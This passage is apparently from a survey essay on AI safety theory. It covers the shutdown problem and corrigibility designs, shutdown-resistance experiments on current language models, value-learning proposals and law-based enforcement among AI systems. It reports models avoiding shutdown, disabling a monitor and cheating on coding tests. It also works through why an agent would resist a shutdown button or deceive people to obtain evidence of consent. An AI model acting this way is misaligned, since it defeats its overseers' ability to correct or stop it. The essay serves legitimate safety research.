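The formula in *Corrigibility* clearly meets only one of the five desiderata, that the system shut down when the button is pressed. It completely fails the one about successors. It prevents the system from using resources to change the chance of a press, but the coin example shows that the system can still have reasons to cause or prevent one. The system also pursues its normal goal only in an odd sense, because it assumes that no press will come.

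"Corrigibility" suggests that the gambling might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what would happen if the button were not pressed, instead of treating an unpressed button as good news. The paper presents successors as a harder problem. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal maximiser until the button is pressed won't spend resources on keeping its successors obedient, because a normal maximiser would consider that useless. Telling the agent to put preserving the button above everything else would make it check the button endlessly, as Bostrom's paperclip counter rechecks its count. Shutdown is also hard to define for an agent that is operating cranes, since stopping them at once could endanger people nearby.

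### A rule instead of a preference

Omohundro sought the same result with a proven rule that the robot shuts down under stated conditions. The rule doesn't depend on balancing scores, so it holds however much the robot expects to gain by running. If the proof also covers limits on how the robot may improve itself, it can extend to some successors. But like any constraint, the rule doesn't remove the robot's motive to keep running.

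Soares and colleagues raised a general objection to this, writing that it seems "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compared it to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread. This is a good reason not to rely on the rule alone, but indifference has gaps that a rule could fill. An indifferent robot has no reason to fight a constraint that stops it from cutting the button's wire, unless the constraint interferes with its normal goal.

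### Newer formal designs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the difficulty extends well beyond the 2015 formula. Most of the assumptions in his theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines in detail, are ordinary conditions on rational preference, such as transitivity. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares about tampering with the shutdown button only for its results. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects from continuing to run, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

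*Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that an agent learns from a shutdown request that continuing may be disastrous, and that if it cares about human wishes, it won't be indifferent to defying them. This argument weakens the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely, but it is less useful for design because it assumes that the agent already cares about the right things.

Thornley's own proposal is to build agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. The robot in the example would compare its options separately for a short run and a long one. In both cases disabling the button wastes a point, so it leaves the button alone. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026 on gridworlds, simple simulated grids in which an agent moves about and collects coins. They measured how evenly each agent spread its choices over the possible lengths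 $l$ with

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2P(l)$$

which is highest when every length is equally likely. The agents came close to the maximum and also collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

The drawback of neutrality is that an agent may forgo a longer run that is worth having. In one grid, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls this loss of performance a high "safety tax".

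Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tried to avoid the tax. The agent first gets the ability to refuse shutdowns and changes of goal at no cost. The designer then scores each action by what it would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused, and pays that score whether it refuses or not. Obeying earns a small bonus. With the earlier numbers and a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

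| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse a press | **10** | 10 |
| Leave the button alone, obey a press | 6 | **10.1** |
| Disable the button, refuse a press | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, obey a press | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now has no reason to disable the button, since refusing a press would achieve the same thing without the extra step, and obeying scores higher than refusing by the amount of the bonus. The agent considers only the immediate reward for each choice, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. The design also seems to solve the coin problem. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent would still have tails after refusing the press, so the arm adds nothing to the score. Soares and colleagues had left similar reasoning, about what would happen if the button were not pressed, for future work.

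Hudson proved that the transformation does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. The proof assumes that the agent's original goal doesn't include keeping that goal unchanged, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. It also assumes that tampering with the button reduces the agent's utility at least slightly. As in the 2015 design, the agent has no reason to repair a broken button. An extension covers successors, but it relies on a known set of actions that create disobedient successors, and it penalizes each of those actions by more than the agent could gain. Hudson left a full definition of that set to later work. An action missing from it would escape the penalty, as robbery from 11 feet did.

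Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed such a plan. When told only to pass the tests, they disabled the monitor in 73% of runs where they knew they could. With the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1% of such runs but still cheated in 92% of runs. This fits the design, which makes a system accept correction but does not improve the goal that needs correcting.

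*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaced the single score with five ranked ones. In order of priority, the agent gains points for waiting for a human decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Unlike the indifferent robot, it therefore has a direct reason to keep its switch working. The weights ensure that lower priorities can't outweigh the first. For example, with weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and task scores between −1 and 1, waiting earns 14 points more than acting without permission, while lying, irreversible effects and the task can together offset at most 13.

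Nayebi also proved that no single reward of the usual kind can meet all five desiderata in every environment of a class where the agent can overwrite its own reward with a larger one and some disasters earn positive reward. Because it is limited to that class, the result doesn't rule out every possible utility function. The guarantees for the five-part design extend to agents that create others, and they weaken gradually if the agent learns the scores with small errors. Obedience alone doesn't ensure good results, so Nayebi also assumes a vigilant human who switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown.

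*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown instruction as part of a game in which the machine tries to satisfy human preferences. It requires the human's preferences about tasks to be independent of preferences about shutdown, so an owner who prefers chess to checkers must do so whether or not he wants the robot switched off.

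*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the AI's goal. If the AI escapes human control, it turns itself off, which also warns its makers that it could escape. Soares and colleagues had already described the danger that an AI without access to its shutdown button may behave badly so that someone presses it. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it looks.

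### Shutdown in current models

One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that an AI's utility function might not be a separate piece of code that anyone could correct. Today's language models have no such code because their behaviour comes from training, so developers have to test whether they accept shutdown. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next one would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also reports a follow-up in which the resistance disappeared after researchers told three models exactly how to allow the shutdown. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

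In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed another ambiguity, which is whether a model knows that a shutdown request is genuine. They inserted requests into recorded sessions of coding and other computer work and let the models check a digital signature. Across seven models and 63,000 trials, models didn't comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of responses, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any model on one set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often because they put the task first or had nearly finished it. This resembles the chess robot's reasoning much more than confusion over instructions does, although a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

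Without signatures, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely disobeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of 32 false ones, while Qwen stopped for none. The formal designs mostly assume that the system can recognise a press of the real button.

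## Goals meant to carry human values or cooperation

A chess robot that accepts shutdown will still take other people's computers until someone shuts it down. Several writers therefore looked for better goals that would lead a system to leave the computers alone because it valued their owners or cooperation with them.

Such a proposal has to specify which values the system should have and how a designer can make the system pursue them. Texts from this period often treat these as one problem, but solving one may not solve the other. A programmer with a perfect moral theory would still need to work out how to represent "person" or "harm" in a machine, and a reliable method of loading values would work equally well for bad ones.

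### Utility engineering

Omohundro used the term "utility engineering" in 2008 for the science of designing utility functions that lead to the results their designers want. He later called for a rigorous science of how goal-driven systems behave and an engineering discipline for designing safe goals. In the cash-machine example, where each penalty looked sensible until the robot responded to it, a utility engineer would work out the response before anyone built the robot.

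The term describes a method and doesn't specify any values. Omohundro wanted a wide public discussion of those values that included people who are not technologists. In his 2007 talk he showed a list of human values that designers might build in, and he praised Bhutan for measuring Gross National Happiness instead of Gross National Product. Such an index may guide a government well, but it would be risky as a machine's entire utility function. If the index came from a survey, the machine could raise it by changing how people answered.

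By 2012 Omohundro hoped to give machines prosocial drives, modelled on the compassion and altruism that balance narrower goals in most people. A utility function would include these drives as terms that give weight to the welfare of others. A chess robot whose utility function counts its neighbour's welfare as well as its own wins has a direct reason not to steal the neighbour's computer. But its designer has to decide whose welfare counts and how to combine the welfare of different people.

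The utilitarian answer is to add everyone's utilities together:

$$U(x)=\sum_i u_i(x)$$

where $u_i(x)$ is the utility of person $i$ in outcome $x$. Omohundro considered this in 2012 and rejected it as a ready answer because of the philosopher Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion". Imagine a world of 1 billion very happy people, each with a utility of 90, and another of 100 billion people who barely get by, each with a utility of 1. The totals are 90 billion and 100 billion, so the sum ranks the crowded, miserable world higher.

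Philosophers treat this as a puzzle about comparing imaginary worlds, but a powerful machine that maximised total utility would have a reason to create the crowded one. Maximising the average instead avoids this result, but the machine could then raise its score by removing people who are less happy than average. Omohundro didn't rule out a good way to combine utilities, but he thought the question needed time and hoped that early, limited systems would help people study it.

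### The complexity of human values

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, made a broader case against simple moral goals. They imagined an all-powerful genie that would return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles and then enforce it throughout the universe forever. They called it a "Golem Genie", after the golems of Jewish folklore, which follow orders exactly. In one version, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. They expected a very capable AI to resemble the genie in its power and its literal reading of instructions, and used the comparison to test several moral theories.

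How a machine would maximise human pleasure depends on what pleasure is. Neuroscientists describe it as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine could therefore alter people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground feels as good as anything can. If any reward signal counts as pleasure, the machine might instead fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each with its signal at the maximum. A machine meant to minimise suffering could do so by painlessly killing everyone.

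Giving an AI the goal of satisfying people's desires has problems, though it sounds safer. One person's desires can contradict each other, and different people's desires conflict. It may also be easier for the AI to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground than to build a world that suits their current desires.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rules work no better. If a rule is not one of the machine's goals, the machine will treat it as an obstacle, as Omohundro had said it would treat barriers to self-improvement. If the rule is one of the goals, someone has to define its terms, such as "harm" and "human" in "Do not harm humans". Defining harm as pain raises the same difficulties that pleasure did.

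They also rejected learning ethics from examples. They quoted Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's story about an army neural network that was trained to detect tanks in photographs of a forest but failed on new pictures. All the training photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Whether or not the story is true, a system trained on examples of good behaviour could make the same kind of mistake.

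They also expected difficulty because psychologists had found that people don't know their own values well. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two photographed women was more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Few noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky had already compared reducing human morality to a simple utility function with compressing a large computer file to 10 bits.

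Omohundro was less pessimistic. He said he had seen no evidence that giving machines goals aligned with human values was extremely hard, although he agreed that simple proposals tend to bring back the same bad behaviour in a more complicated form. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* objects that much of machine ethics has focused on negative results like this one, and argues that thinking about machines can help people choose an ethical system. A programmer can't implement a theory whose main terms are vague, so trying to implement one shows where it needs work. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledged that they couldn't show every theory fails, and listed more than a dozen they hadn't tested.

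Their examples are convincing for a literal-minded machine with unlimited power and a goal that nobody can correct, but they give less reason to doubt a weaker system whose owners can change its goal after the first bad result. The complexity of values is also a better argument against writing them down than against having a machine learn them. Nobody can list the rules for recognising a face either, yet programs learn to do it from examples. The story about the tanks is only a warning that such learning can go wrong.

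### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture of a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. Friendliness would be the system's highest goal, and everything else would matter only as a means to it. A Friendly robot would play chess because it was good for people, and would have no reason to play if playing required stealing. This arrangement determines how goals relate to one another, but it does not define Friendliness.

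In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed defining an AI's goal by a procedure called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. It would then act on the wishes that agree with each other.

Muehlhauser and Helm illustrated value extrapolation with Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't. A system that satisfies her present desires gives her the cake, while one that extrapolates her values may not. They recommended such approaches because extrapolation allows for moral progress instead of fixing one generation's values, and because reflection may remove some contradictions. But they also asked whose values to extrapolate, which algorithm to use, and how far different people's values would converge. The last question is the most serious because, if people still disagree after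 learning everything relevant, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't give the machine a goal on the matters that divide them.

One suggestion for working out what people value came from brain research. One valuation system in the brain repeats whatever worked before, while another plans using a model of the world. People may choose inconsistently because the two compete, so the planning system could still contain a consistent utility function. Extracting that function might be easier than inferring one from behaviour. Deciding that only the planning system represents what a person really values would still be a moral judgement.

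Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, preferred to avoid the extrapolation of values used in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In their example, Bob Jones often strongly wants to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. CEV leaves out this desire because of Bob's aspiration. Goertzel's alternative looks for a compact and consistent set of values close to those people hold now, and leaves out the desire because few people share it. He and Pitt came to call this "coherent blended volition", to make clear that they didn't mean an average. Each group has to agree that the blend contains enough of what is essential to its own view. The method requires less guesswork than CEV but gives less protection when a bad desire is common.

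### Cooperation as the highest goal

Mark Waser proposed a much simpler goal. In 2008, the year of Omohundro's main paper, Waser argued that intelligent behaviour naturally tends towards a universal foundation for ethics. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014), he again answered the claim that AI systems would behave like sociopaths, arguing that any intelligence with enough foresight will realise that ignoring other people's interests works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

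Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman answered in 2010 by asking what happens if the AI is so powerful that people can't threaten it. In Shulman's comparison between cooperation and attack, Waser's villagers matter because they lower the system's chance of victory. If victory is certain, the system refrains from attacking only when cooperation is worth at least as much to it as winning.

Waser claimed that cooperation will eventually be in an AI's interest, because many diverse minds do better than a single immense one. That argument might persuade a system that wants scientific discoveries, but it is less likely to persuade a chess-playing robot, which could use the resources of everyone it defeated to play more games. Waser accepted that a badly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem, so he wanted to build cooperation in.

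He adopted the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of morality as whatever suppresses or regulates selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible. The system would have moral emotions that it couldn't modify, and these would restrain it much as guilt and shame restrain people who might otherwise talk themselves into a crime. One such emotion would make the system unwilling to be without equals. If this worked, the system wouldn't want the overwhelming power that Fox and Shulman worried about.

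Waser cited Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and scored their usefulness, as a reason to protect these emotions. One rule earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers for every valuable conjecture. Lenat then put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it. This was enough for Eurisko, but Omohundro's objection to built-in revulsions applies to a more capable system, which might build an assistant without the emotions.

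In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, Waser wrote that one should maximise the fulfilment of all conscious and willed goals, counting their number and diversity equally and giving one's own goals the same weight as those of others. A commenter replied that this was too confused for a person to follow, let alone to program into an AI. In 2011, Waser had tried to make the idea more exact by listing subgoals that almost everyone has, including survival, efficiency, community and protection from fraud. A machine could then score an action by its effect on those subgoals for other individuals.

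### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey took a different route in 2011. He wanted to avoid both writing the utility function by hand and training the system with rewards, because a system that pursues rewards has a reason to seize control of the reward signal. His value learner starts with many possible utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which is correct. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses

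$$a_t^*=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\sum_h P_1(h\mid h_{<t},a)\sum_U U(h)\,P_2(U\mid h)$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history of actions and observations so far, and $h$ is a complete history that might follow from action $a$. $P_1$ is the probability of that history, as in Omohundro's formula. The inner sum is new. It adds up the history's scores under every candidate utility function $U$, each weighted by $P_2$, the probability that $U$ is the right one given the evidence in the history.

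Suppose the chess robot could use its neighbour's computer. It considers two utility functions possible: one counts only chess, and the other also counts the neighbour's right to the computer. With invented numbers, and a 20% probability for the function that includes the neighbour, the scores are:

| Option | Only chess counts | Neighbour counts too | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the computer | 100 | −200 | 40 |
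| Ask to borrow it | 60 | 60 | **60** |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot asks for the computer instead of stealing it, even though it thinks that probably only chess counts. It is cautious because it is uncertain, and theft would be much worse under the second function than it would be good under the chess function. If the probability of the second function fell below about 13%, the robot would take the computer.

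The formula takes $P_2$ as given, so a designer has to specify what counts as evidence about values, and much of the original difficulty lies in that step. Suppose $P_2$ treats the neighbour's "yes" as evidence, however the robot obtained it. The robot could deceive him into agreeing, which would lower the probability of the second function to 5%, and taking the computer would then score 85. A better rule would discount a "yes" obtained by deception, but the designer would also have to anticipate pressure, flattery and every other way to produce misleading evidence. Armstrong's work on value selection, which extended his idea of utility indifference, addressed the incentive to manipulate evidence.

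Waser's goal changes the calculation. Suppose the robot gains 100 points by taking the computer and the neighbour, who rarely uses it, loses 30. If both count equally, taking it is worth 70 and asking is worth 60, so the cooperative robot steals. Waser's partial answer was to use the average effect of a type of action as a guide. If other people lose 300 points in an average theft, the robot scores this one at −200 and asks instead. But it might classify the action as overnight use of an idle machine, which does much less harm on average. The designer then has to say which description applies, so the problem with the cash machine recurs.

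Both designs improve on the original robot, which would take the computer without considering its owner. The value learner can also discover its mistakes. If the neighbour objects, $P_2$ can shift towards the function that counts his rights, whereas Waser's robot follows its fixed goal even if the scoring is mistaken.

### Model-based utility functions

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin thought much of the earlier work, including Omohundro's and Waser's, was carefully reasoned but not mathematical. In 2012 he contrasted it with Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of agents that learn models of their environments. Hibbard's own designs use Hutter's framework to deal with self-delusion, in which an agent alters what it observes instead of changing the world.

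A chess robot whose utility function depends on its camera images could tape a picture of a winning position over the lens. If honest play wins 6 of the next 10 games while the picture shows 10 wins, the function prefers the picture. Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility in two steps. In simplified form,

$$q=\underset{m}{\operatorname{argmax}}\,P(h\mid m)\,P(m),\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,U_q(z)$$

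The agent first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$, taking into account how probable each model $m$ was at the start. It then uses $q$ to estimate the actual state of the world, $z$, and scores that state instead of the images. The robot's model includes the tape, so the robot predicts that if it covers the lens, the camera will show 10 wins but the robot will win no games. Covering the lens therefore scores 0, and honest play scores 6.

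Omohundro had similarly advised in 2008 that a utility function should refer to the world and not to an internal register. Hibbard's version shows how this could work for an agent that has to learn what the world contains. $U_q$ is difficult to define because the designer has to describe a won chess game well enough to find it in whatever model the agent learns. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) expected future systems to have models of society far too complex for people to understand. It would then be hard to check that the part of the model the system treats as "human welfare" corresponds to human welfare.

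A robot with an accurate model could still steal a computer, so Hibbard combined the method with values learned statistically from people. He considered accurately learned values the key to avoiding harmful drives. But such a system might change people to make them easier to please, the danger that Muehlhauser and Helm had described for desire satisfaction. Hibbard's answer was a utility function that uses the values of people at one time to evaluate the world at another. If tomorrow's outcome is judged by the neighbour's values today, drugging him so that he gladly gives up his computer doesn't improve the score. The drawback is that today's people might also condemn changes that their descendants would have good reasons to make.

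### Keeping the values and improving the odds

Roman Yampolskiy doubted that machines should make ethical decisions. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, called machine ethics the wrong approach and proposed replacing it with a science of safety engineering, which would aim for systems that can prove they remain safe. Yet Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, asked for systems with human-friendly values that they provably retain through repeated self-improvement. Safety engineering therefore doesn't remove the need for ethics, because developers would still have to decide which values are friendly.

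The proposal is mainly about preserving values. If it succeeded, the chess robot could rewrite its algorithms many times and still respect its neighbour's property. But a system with this kind of proof would keep mistaken values just as reliably. The more firmly a system keeps its first values, the more important it is that they allow for later correction.

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee that an AI would be friendly, by proof or otherwise, and instead tried to make it more likely. They proposed something like raising a child, in which an AI able to acquire ethical knowledge would learn through rich interaction with people, in stages suited to its development. The AI should also have a stable hierarchy of goals and improve itself slowly at first, with people closely involved.

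Other proposals concern the system's surroundings. Developers would link it closely to the "Global Brain", the collective intelligence of people and their networks, and encourage discussion that builds consensus between opposing views. AI systems would form a community and support one another. Ethical theory and software would advance together, and development would begin early, before there was enough technology for people with little interest in ethics to rush ahead.

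These measures do not require an exact definition of human values, which makes them more practical than CEV. But nobody can say how much any of them changes the odds of a good outcome, or tell whether a well-taught system has learned ethics or only how its teachers expect it to behave. Starting early helps only if careful developers stay ahead. Goertzel and Pitt favoured open-source development partly because more people could find flaws, but acknowledged that it could give malicious groups the same tools.

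### From utility functions to training

*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019) names three learning methods as the usual approaches to value alignment: reinforcement learning (training with rewards), reward modelling (learning what to reward) and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from behaviour). It argues instead for going back to explicit utility functions, which society would write with help from science.

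Developers of language models in 2025 and 2026 generally took a different approach. They trained a model on text, had people or other models compare its answers, and then trained it further to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some also judged answers against principles they had written in ordinary language, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. The values influence the training, but the finished model contains no separate utility function that a designer could read or correct.

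This practice avoids some of the trouble with literal definitions. A language model's training data uses the word "suffering" in so many contexts that the model is unlikely to interpret a request to reduce suffering as a request to kill everyone. But a model can interpret a request correctly and still not act on it, and training on preferences can fail in the same way as the tank detector. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn to flatter them instead of giving truthful answers.

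## Laws and enforcement among intelligent systems

Laws can restrain a machine whose designers gave it bad values, or no values beyond playing chess. In his November 2007 talk *Self-Improving AI and Designing 2030*, Omohundro noted that about 3% of people are sociopaths with no conscience, yet society mostly keeps them civil by reliably imposing punishments that outweigh what they hope to gain from bad behaviour. He expected ordinary people to be too weak to punish advanced AI systems in this way, so other AI systems would have to do it for them.

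### Making harm unprofitable

Suppose robbing a bank would bring the chess robot computing power worth 100 extra wins, which it keeps even if guards catch it. If $q$ is the chance of being caught and $F$ is the number of wins the punishment costs, the law deters the robbery only if

$$qF>100$$

If the guards catch one robber in four, the punishment has to take away more than 400 wins to deter robbery, but if they catch nine in ten, a loss of 112 wins is enough.

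A punishment can take from the robot only what it still has to lose. When the technician was about to unplug the robot after its current game, that game was worth 2,000 points and resisting was worth 20,000. A court could take away only the 2,000 points, so no sentence would have deterred the robot. Deterrence is therefore weakest against a system that already expects destruction, and offering a milder alternative helps. Omohundro's *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* and related posts from 2013 suggested that criminal systems might agree to add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid incarceration.

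Economists would call the robot's harm to others an externality, which Helbling (2017) defines in *Externalities* as a large indirect effect of a decision on people not directly involved in it. Making the robot pay for the harm "internalises" it, which isn't quite the same as making crime unprofitable. If the robot gains 100 points by taking a neighbour's computer and the neighbour loses 30, a charge of 30 covers the harm, but the robot still gains by taking it. Omohundro's rule would set the charge above 100 and protect the neighbour's right to refuse. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) applies internalisation to AI systems in general, but accepts that some potential harms may be so serious that society is better off not using the system at all.

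In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro recommended beginning with a "universal constitution". It would list the rights that people most want every individual to have, and set up ways for society to protect them even when its members include many different kinds of intelligent system. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (Johnston, 2023) cites the passage as a precedent for controlling AI through law.

In his November 2007 talk, Omohundro listed questions that such a constitution would have to answer. He thought unmodified humans would need special rights, because more capable entities would otherwise trample them economically. The drafters would then have to decide whether someone half human and half AI qualifies. He also favoured a limit on how large any entity could grow, though he did not know where to set it, and probably a limit on offspring, since an entity able to make a million copies of itself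 could use up everyone's resources.

### Social contracts

According to Omohundro's slides from early 2009, an agreement among people, AI systems and hybrids would have to be enforced by its own participants, preserve human rights and property rights, and stay stable against malicious members, accidental runaway, collusion and deception.

The slides' first example is driving on the right. Once everyone else does it, a driver who keeps left endangers himself, so the rule needs little enforcement. Changing it requires everyone to switch at once, as Sweden did on 3 September 1967.

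A ban on robbery is harder to maintain, because a robber gains most when everyone else obeys. Enforcers also need a reason to act. A guard designed only to win chess games will let the chess robot get away with robbery if catching it would mean five fewer wins for the guard and no benefit. The slides therefore include "punishing non-punishers" and watching the watchers. Another solution, from Shulman, is to add a desire for retribution to a system's utility function, but this deters attackers only if they know about it. Omohundro's list of useful technologies includes source code and utility functions that a system can reveal to others.

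*Internal vs. External* (2026), which compares ways of producing constitutions for groups of AI agents, illustrates the problem of who pays for enforcement. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common pool, an evolutionary process produced a rule that an agent should spend one of its own tokens to punish anyone who had contributed less than 10 in the previous round. Agents that deliberated instead adopted a minimum contribution of 1% of wealth, with any shortfall deducted "automatically". The evolved rule specifies who enforces it and at what cost, but the deliberated rule takes enforcement for granted, which a constitution for real machines couldn't do.

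Omohundro also argued in 2011 that limits on computation can support cooperation, citing Abraham Neyman's work on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each does better in any single round by defecting. If both know that there will be 100 rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first. A player without enough memory to count the rounds can't tell when the last one has come, so cooperation can survive. The effect weakens as memory grows relative to the length of the game, which makes it an uncertain basis for cooperation among self-improving machines.

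Omohundro drew on biology for ways to protect against machines that won't cooperate, comparing criminals who exploit society to cancer cells that exploit the body, and police and courts to the immune system. In 2011, he proposed a global "immune system" against accidents and malicious systems. Early safe AI systems would help design it. They would also analyse interactions between people and AI systems to find social contracts that lead to stable cooperation.

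### Seven kinds of harmful system

In 2013, Omohundro listed the systems that this infrastructure would have to stop, from bad to worse "according to one ethical scale":

| Kind | Description |
|---|---|
| Sloppy | Its designers meant it to be safe but made mistakes |
| Simplistic | Its designers meant no harm, but it has harmful side effects |
| Greedy | It gains utility by controlling as much matter and free energy as possible |
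| Destructive | It gains utility by using up free energy as fast as possible |
| Murderous | It gains utility by destroying other systems |
| Sadistic | It gains utility by thwarting other systems' goals |
| Sadoprolific | It gains utility by creating as many systems as possible and thwarting them |

The chess robot is a simplistic harmful system. Other kinds of harmful system are not much harder to build once designs for powerful systems are widely available, because only the utility function has to change. For example, putting a minus sign in front of the utilitarian sum of everyone's utility turns a benevolent machine into a sadistic one.

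The kinds of harmful system respond differently to law. A greedy system wants resources, so others can fine it or trade with it. Omohundro thought the later kinds would be especially hard to contain because they have no positive goals to bargain for, though he described a bargain that Bostrom had suggested. Suppose a destructive system has a 30% chance of surviving to destroy everything, which it values at 100, giving it an expected utility of 30. Another system offers it a 90% chance of destroying everything outside a "protected zone", which it values at 60. The offer has an expected utility of 54, so the destructive system accepts. A new system then replaces both, pursuing the destructive goal outside the zone and the other system's goal inside it.

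Omohundro considered the changeover very dangerous because either side could cheat, and he suggested using formal methods to assure both sides that the new system would honour the terms. Even with that assurance, the bargain is a last resort for those who make it and does not help anyone outside the zone.

It is better to act against harmful AI systems early. Omohundro identified three points of intervention: preventing a harmful system's creation, detecting and stopping it early in its deployment, and stopping it after it has gained significant resources. He compared such systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out at first but can become extremely difficult to contain.

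### How strong the enforcers must be

Late intervention is difficult partly because harmful systems, which don't have to observe the limits that guarantee safety, can act more aggressively and use their resources more efficiently. According to Omohundro, safe systems therefore need more resources to match harmful ones. If safety checks take up 20% of a safe system's resources, for instance, it needs 125 units to equal a harmful system with 100.

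Matching the harmful system's power wouldn't be enough to stop it, because a defender may be able to hold out against a stronger attacker. Omohundro (2009) explained this with "game theoretic physics" in his slides for *Creating a Cooperative Future*. A machine with no rivals would make itself compact to save energy, but one in a conflict would make its structure and behaviour complicated, so that its opponent has to waste resources sensing, storing and predicting them. Omohundro called the resulting stalemate "Mutually Assured Distraction" and argued that the resources it consumes give both sides a motive to make peace.

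The defender's advantage comes from problems that are easier to pose than to solve. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product can take far longer. "Energy encryption" applies this asymmetry to physical resources. The slides don't define the term, but the idea appears to be that a system can arrange its energy so that others would use more energy finding or extracting it than they would gain. If a defender hides 100 units of energy in one of 1,000 equally likely arrangements, and an attacker uses one unit to test each, the attacker will use about 500 units on average to gain 100. A robot that wants energy for chess will therefore leave the defender alone.

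This protection won't deter a murderous system, which is willing to lose energy if its target dies, and an attacker may be able to smash a hiding place without solving the puzzle. Omohundro also assumed that P does not equal NP, the unproven but widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee the reliably hard puzzles a defender needs, because it concerns only the hardest cases of a problem.

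By 2013, Omohundro had described three ranges of relative strength. A system with too little matter or free energy can neither defend itself nor attack successfully. An attacker with a large enough multiple of the defender's resources can win by assigning a sufficiently strong force to each small part of the defender. Between these extremes, the weaker side can survive for long periods and neither side can take over the other.

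If defenders can hold out against somewhat stronger attackers, people could live alongside machines stronger than they are, but harmful systems could also resist stronger enforcers. For example, if an attacker needs five times the defender's effective strength to win, safe enforcers that lose 20% of their resources to safety checks need 625 units to defeat a harmful system with 100. A higher multiple would make coexistence easier but law enforcement harder. Omohundro didn't know the real multiple and wanted researchers to find it.

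Enforcers this strong could also seize power themselves. In his slides, Omohundro proposes limiting the power of any individual and having groups do the enforcing. In the example, if no member may hold more than 100 units, at least seven have to act together. But a group able to defeat any lawbreaker could also turn on a member that has done nothing wrong. Omohundro therefore calls for preventing "certain kinds of collusion", though dangerous collusion is hard to distinguish from the cooperation that enforcement requires.

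### Shulman on conflict and cooperation

Enforcers may not have to fight a system that might lose. Shulman's comparison between cooperation and attack implies that an AI indifferent to people is less dangerous when its chance of victory is low, both because it is less likely to win and because it has less reason to attack.

Suppose an AI values peaceful trade with people at 60, victory over them at 100 and defeat at 0. If it has a 10% chance of winning, an attack has an expected value of 10, so it cooperates. If its power grows until it has an 80% chance, an attack has an expected value of 80, so it fights. Its values are the same in both cases, but it prefers fighting once its chance of winning exceeds 60%.

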